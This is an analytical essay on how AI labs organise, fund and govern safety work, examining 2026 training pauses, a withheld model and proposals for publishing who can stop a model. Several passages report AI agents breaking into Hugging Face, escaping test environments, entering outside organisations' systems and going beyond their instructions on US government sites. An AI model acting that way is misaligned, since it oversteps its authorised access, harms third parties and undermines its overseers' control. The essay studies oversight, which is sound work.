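| Meta | Mostly inside AI product and research groups since 2023 | Managers of those groups | None known |
| xAI | Small group that lost several members | Unclear since the departures | None known |

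Cash budgets are even harder to find. OpenAI publishes some of its grants. Business Today (2026) reported that the company gave $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, an independent research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. This is large for outside alignment research but only about 0.02 percent of OpenAI's costs in 2025. The figure excludes OpenAI's internal spending, which is probably much larger.

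### Counting people, papers and grades

The best-known estimate of OpenAI's safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the company in 2024. He estimated that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and that about 16 were left by August of that year, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). He knew the people involved, but he was also a critic who had lost confidence in the company. Including staff who worked on misuse of ChatGPT would have produced a much higher number. His estimate of 16 can't be compared with DeepMind's 30 to 50, because Kokotajlo and Shah may have counted different kinds of work as safety.

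Safety papers are easier to count than the resources behind them. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine types of research. The results show which subjects the companies were willing to publish on, but they are a poor guide to resources because a short paper counts as much as one that took a year of experiments. Google DeepMind has also become slower to publish, so a fall in its papers might reflect secrecy instead of less work.

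Companies' own labels don't solve the problem. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed nine recent items in mid-November 2026, six of them labeled "Safety". One of these was a report that included new protections for teenagers. A post on how OpenAI detects misalignment in its most advanced models was labeled "Security", so a count of "Safety" posts would have excluded it.

A deeper difficulty is that much safety work also improves the product. Before 2023 OpenAI's alignment team trained models with human feedback, and Leike contributed to InstructGPT and ChatGPT. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This made the models less likely to produce harmful text and much more useful to customers, so an accountant could reasonably assign the cost to safety or to products. If a lab counts all such work as safety, its safety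 budget will look large even if it spends little on dangers that don't affect sales.

Staff numbers also don't reflect the pace of releases. Suppose a lab has 40 people and ten weeks to test a new model, or 400 person-weeks of work. A year later it has 60 testers but only four weeks before each release, or 240 person-weeks. Each model now gets 40 percent less testing, even though the team has grown by half. Chen's remark about shorter release cycles suggests that this problem is not just theoretical.

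The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire to the companies, and eight outside experts graded the results. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. None scored above a D for preparing for existential risks. The grades cover whistleblowing rules, safety plans and openness as well as research, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more without assigning more chips to safety. The grades also predate OpenAI's reorganisation in the summer of 2026.

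Employees know more than any of these counts show, but the public mostly hears from those who quit. People who leave over safety are more likely to be unhappy with it than those who stay, and those who stay have shares and careers to protect. An anonymous survey of a whole lab, with the same questions each year about compute, time and authority, would be more reliable than resignation letters.

### Separate teams or shared responsibility

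Under the multitask model, rewards for product work can crowd out safety work, which is one argument for a separate safety team. Such a team can also report a problem without having to meet the launch date itself, and its members can compare risks across subjects. Constantin argued that after OpenAI divided up the Preparedness work, no single team had a complete view of the risks. A model that can both improve its own code and break into computers is more dangerous than either ability alone suggests, and separate specialists might each see only part of that danger.

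Chen argued for putting the two kinds of work closer together. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, he told Wired that safety staff needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Early involvement matters because a team that first sees a model just before release can recommend a delay or a filter but has little chance to change how the model learned to behave. In February 2026, OpenAI had likewise said that responsible development needed safety work tightly integrated with the rest.

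OpenAI's new monitoring system is an example of what integration can do. The system can page the safety, security and research teams together when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Researchers have to build such a control into the training process. But OpenAI did not extend it to all training and tests in which its most capable models use tools until after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

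The Hugging Face attack doesn't show which arrangement is better. It came within days of the merger of safety and research, so the merger is very unlikely to have caused it. OpenAI had a separate head of safety systems while it built the environment the agents escaped from, but nobody outside the company knows whether he warned about it or could have stopped the tests.

OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own name and leaders but not its own chips. It had to request them through the same budget process as everyone else, from managers who were also responsible for the company's main models. Its history therefore suggests less that separate teams fail than that they need a claim on compute that executives can't easily refuse. OpenAI has since given safety work priority in at least one case. When it moved research to more secure systems in August 2026, it said safety and alignment work would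 go first.

A sensible compromise is to put safety researchers in the teams that train models, and keep a smaller group outside those teams to test the models and report directly to the board. The researchers on the training teams would have early access to the models, and the smaller group wouldn't depend on the research chief for approval or chips. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can already receive such reports, although it seems to have few staff of its own.

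### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever chose a more radical way to protect safety research from products. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, he founded Safe Superintelligence with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. The company planned to build only a safe superintelligence and to sell nothing until it had done so. digidai (2026), in *OpenAI 2024-2025*, called the company's name an implicit rebuke to OpenAI.

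Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion for this plan within three months and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, with a few dozen employees at most. But without products of its own, it could still lose staff to companies with products. Meta tried to buy it in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, Meta hired Gross. Sutskever then became chief executive.

In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that $3 billion went further than it seemed to. Larger labs, he argued, spend much of their money on serving customers, sales staff and product features, so the gap in research was smaller than the gap in fundraising. The argument was reasonable at the time, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that it weakened quickly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent an estimated two times as much on compute for research and internal use as Safe Superintelligence had raised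 in total by late 2025. Serving customers took up some of Anthropic's chips, but the revenue helped pay for more.

Sutskever had also become less certain about avoiding products. He told Patel that the company might release something earlier than planned, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. Investors may also eventually expect sales. By the end of 2025 Safe Superintelligence had released no model and published almost nothing about its research, so outsiders could confirm that it had avoided product pressure but not that it had made AI safer.

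## Whether structure changed decisions under pressure

Safe Superintelligence has almost no revenue, so it rarely has to choose between revenue and its mission. Larger labs do face that choice, and their decisions are some evidence of whether a foundation, trust or committee changes what a company does.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six directors. On 17 November four of them, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chair of the board. They said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them.

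The OpenAI board's legal powers worked as written when it dismissed Sam Altman. As TIME explained, the directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board. Investors couldn't vote against the dismissal, no court overturned it, and the board named two interim chief executives within three days.

But the directors couldn't make anyone stay. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new AI research group to lead, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so employees who moved there could have continued much of their work. If they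 had left, the board would have kept the company and its charter but lost nearly all the staff who could build its models.

Altman returned after five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable, and that threat gave investors a reason to demand Altman's return before their investments lost their value.

It is less clear that this was a conflict between safety and revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that the directors had concerns about Altman's transparency, his communication and the company's safety processes, and that Toner later accused him of withholding information. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, when Altman was again running the company, the firm found that the directors had acted within their authority. It also found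 that they had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. During the five days, the old directors explained very little in public, which gave employees few reasons to support them. A board that blocked a particular model and explained the danger might have kept the support of more employees.

Toner and McCauley argued in an Economist article, quoted by TIME, that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of profit and that governments had to take an active role.

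In September 2024 OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay releases, whereas an earlier committee that included Altman could only make recommendations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. This gave directors an option that is much less likely to provoke a revolt than dismissing the chief executive, because in a delay he keeps his job and the staff keep most of the value of their shares.

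### OpenAI's pauses and the model it withheld

The next serious test followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Afterwards, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

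A second reason for caution arose while OpenAI was making these changes. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point while it worked out further protections.

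OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted that run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it released the model, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group.

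The framework probably influenced these decisions, but it is a company policy, and a lab without a foundation could adopt the same one. OpenAI also judged for itself when its protections were good enough to resume. Its posts about the pause describe what "we" decided and don't name a board, committee or foundation. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pause, and it was trailing a competitor in revenue at the time. According to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with roughly $40 billion at OpenAI.

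OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). In one case, agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, but didn't say who would decide that.

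Three days later the company announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. This suggests that safety staff had influence even after the company had dissolved several of their teams. It is weaker evidence of the Foundation's influence, since Jain works for the company.

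The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may still have been involved. Its two earlier requests for delays weren't public when it made them, so it could have made another in private. Managers may also act before the committee has to order them to, and outsiders couldn't distinguish that influence from managers' own caution.

### Anthropic's weaker pledge and its delays

Anthropic's most important decision about pausing came before these incidents, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which tied the release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. The version without the pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant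 lead over a competitor.

Anthropic had weakened the policy before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, it had described the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. That revision allowed Anthropic's board to change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trustees had a right to advise but no veto. The public doesn't know what advice they gave in 2026.

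Anthropic has a trust that elects directors, but this did not prevent the company from withdrawing one of its best-known safety promises. That doesn't prove the trust failed, because trustees could have sincerely supported the change if they thought pausing alone would put a less careful lab in front.

Anthropic stopped some of its work within months of adopting its new policy in February, which Transformer had covered under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls AI development, reports that Anthropic eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. It then suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises. These suspensions were much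 narrower than the general pause Anthropic had once promised, so they don't contradict the February policy.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave the company behind competitors. But theft of the model would also have removed Anthropic's commercial advantage, so a company seeking only profit might have made the same choice. It is unclear from the reports on the filing whether the board or the trust took part in the decision.

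Mission and revenue conflict more directly when Anthropic's customers break its rules. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its policies or commercial terms. That would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them. Faster enforcement would reduce its sales, so changes in this percentage could show how much revenue the company is willing to give up without a public crisis.

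In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* (2026). That is roughly 4 percent of Anthropic's total compute if research takes about two-thirds of it. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received less, 1 to 2 percent, but the Anthropic figure covers the whole company's safety work rather than a single team's. One week is also too short to show a trend.

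### Similar decisions under different owners

Meta has no foundation or trust to protect a mission, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of its votes. In September he said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

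| Decision in 2026 | Reason given | Who decided, on the public record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February | Unwilling to pause without a significant lead over competitors | The company; trustees could only advise |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, announced in August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities | The company; no board body named |
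| Anthropic suspends some tests and training, summer | Models entered outsiders' systems | The company; no board body named |
| Anthropic delays training a new model, disclosed in October | Protection against theft | The company; no board body named |
| OpenAI pauses training of its latest models, September | Agents went beyond their instructions | The company; no board body named |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Risk of unauthorised behaviour | The company; its head of safety systems explained why |
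| Meta delays a Muse model, by mid-September | Safety and security | The company, which Zuckerberg controls |

Meta delayed its model without having a mission-protecting structure, which weakens the claim that restraint depends on legal form. But Meta has published much less about its delay than OpenAI has about its pauses, so it's hard to compare how much each company gave up. If Meta only took a week to fix a known flaw, that would be routine for any software company.

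Three companies are too few to establish whether structure or outside pressure determines what a lab does after a serious incident. Suppose that if structure decides, a lab with a mission-protecting structure has a 90 percent chance of holding something back after such an incident, and an ordinary lab has a 30 percent chance. If outside pressure decides, every lab has an 80 percent chance. The probability that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all hold something back is then about 24 percent if structure decides (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3) and about 51 percent if pressure does (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The evidence therefore favours pressure by about two to one, but if Meta had released its model on time, the same assumptions would have favoured structure by more than four to one.

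The calculation also wrongly assumes that the three decisions were independent. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the Hugging Face attack had started a broader shift in how the labs thought about scaling safely. Anthropic and Meta had both seen their own models escape test environments. The labs were responding to the same kind of danger at about the same time, with lawmakers watching. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington.

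Planned stock market listings further complicate the comparison. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June, and Anthropic was preparing its own. A delay can make a company's growth look weaker, but another break-in shortly before a listing could frighten investors more. According to ThePrint's summary of a TIME interview, Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". He may have meant it, but caution was also in OpenAI's commercial interest at the time.

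Investors might become less patient with a lab's caution once it goes public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to value its stock less. A more informative test would be whether a listed lab, in a quiet year, gives up a profitable product because of a danger that only its own researchers can see.

### What older companies show

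Researchers have more evidence from other industries, where foundations and founders have controlled companies for decades. Foundations control several large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with companies that had other kinds of owners. The foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004), an earlier study of companies listed in Copenhagen, found that foundation-owned companies performed about as well financially as the others.

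These results counter the objection that a foundation can't run a competitive business. They also suggest that foundations are patient owners, which could help a lab that needs time for safety tests. However, founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation when the company is already stable, so the foundation may not be why the company lasts. Labs with enormous chip bills also can't keep their borrowing low.

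The evidence on public benefit corporations is less encouraging. In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon studied about 300 that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019 and found that ordinary venture capital firms readily invested in them. Investors may have accepted the form because it takes so little power from them. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten early benefit corporations had published the social impact reports that state laws required. Most of these companies were small, so the low rate may reflect neglected paperwork more than a lack of commitment to their social purpose. Boston 25 News reported that only a few benefit corporations have listed shares, including the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, and that all are much smaller than Anthropic.

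*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) examined American companies with two classes of shares between 1995 and 2002. A company's market value tended to be higher when insiders had a larger economic stake and lower when they held more of the votes. This is a warning for shareholders of Meta and Anthropic, whose founders have many more votes than their economic stakes would normally give them. But a low market value could mean that founders waste money or that they pursue aims other investors don't share, possibly including safety.

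These studies measure finances, survival or reporting. They don't test whether an owner stopped a dangerous product while competitors kept selling theirs, which is the decision that matters most at a frontier lab.

### Competition and legal power

Sceptics argue that competition overrides structure. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Anthropic's governance weak and opaque, and suggests that the company's need for money and its wish to keep up with competitors drive its decisions more than its formal safety arrangements do. It also finds no clear account of how Anthropic would decide to stop building larger models. Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February supports this view, as does its position in the prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

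Competition can influence even directors who care only about the mission. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes Anthropic's belief that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. A trustee who accepts this will see a strong market position as part of the mission and may approve the same fast release that a profit-seeking director would. In that case, the trust's independence changes little. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press that competition from less guarded Chinese models might also lead American labs to reconsider their restrictions.

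The best defense of these structures is that their legal powers matter in rare crises, so ordinary decisions are a poor measure of their value. Most of the time, a lab's managers and its foundation or trust want similar things. The powers become important if a new chief executive abandons the mission, or if investors try to replace managers who are protecting it. OpenAI's directors removed their chief executive in a single day, which Meta's directors could hardly do against Zuckerberg's votes. The removal did not last, but a future board that explained its reasons publicly and had staff support might succeed. The attorneys general could bargain over OpenAI's 2025 restructuring only because a charity controlled the company.

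This reply is reasonable, but it makes the effect of structure hard to test. If only a rare crisis counts as a test, years of unused powers could mean that a safeguard is strong or that it is useless. Bank supervision provides a cautionary example. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Switzerland's financial regulator had wide powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

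Directors also can't act on problems they don't know about. According to the same paper, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its significance only after an audit in July. If the engineers didn't grasp the problem, the safety committee probably couldn't have grasped it from their reports, so more legal power would have made little difference during those two months.

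### Publishing who can stop a model

*Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) proposes a way to make such cases easier to judge. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to make a difference. They draw on fifty older arrangements, including football referees and bank supervisors, to argue that most safeguards began as one simple rule. They therefore ask labs to start by publishing information, which a lab can do without waiting for a law or its competitors.

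One document, a governance map, would list who can stop a large training run, a model's release or an agent working outside its test environment, who can overrule that person, and who must hear about it. For OpenAI, it would show whether Jain can hold back a model herself, whether Altman can overrule her, and when the Foundation's committee has to be told. For Anthropic, it would show when the trustees learn of a dispute.

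The second document would be a decision register, which the lab would fill in before acting. Each entry would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether it could still be reversed, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would read the full entry. The public would see a summary naming the person responsible but not the staff who objected, so that junior employees could object without fear of punishment.

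OpenAI's August announcement meets part of this standard. It gives dates, the length of the pause and the reasons for it, and the company did stop some work. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell who proposed the pause, who opposed it or who approved the restart on 28 August. With a register, outsiders could see whether the Foundation's committee changed the decision, only learned of it or played no part.

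Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a register can become an empty formality. Managers could leave out the early decisions that make a release almost inevitable, or record an objection only after it could no longer change anything. A lab that published both documents could also still ignore a warning. The paper therefore proposes adding a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop specified actions, and later legislation. All participating labs would contribute to a fund that pays the supervisor, so no single lab could stop paying a supervisor who disagreed with it.

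The first step carries little risk for a lab, since it reveals how the lab makes decisions and not how its models work. The contract is harder because if only one lab accepted an outside veto, it could fall behind its competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. As of October, Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no lab that had said who outside the company could stop anything.
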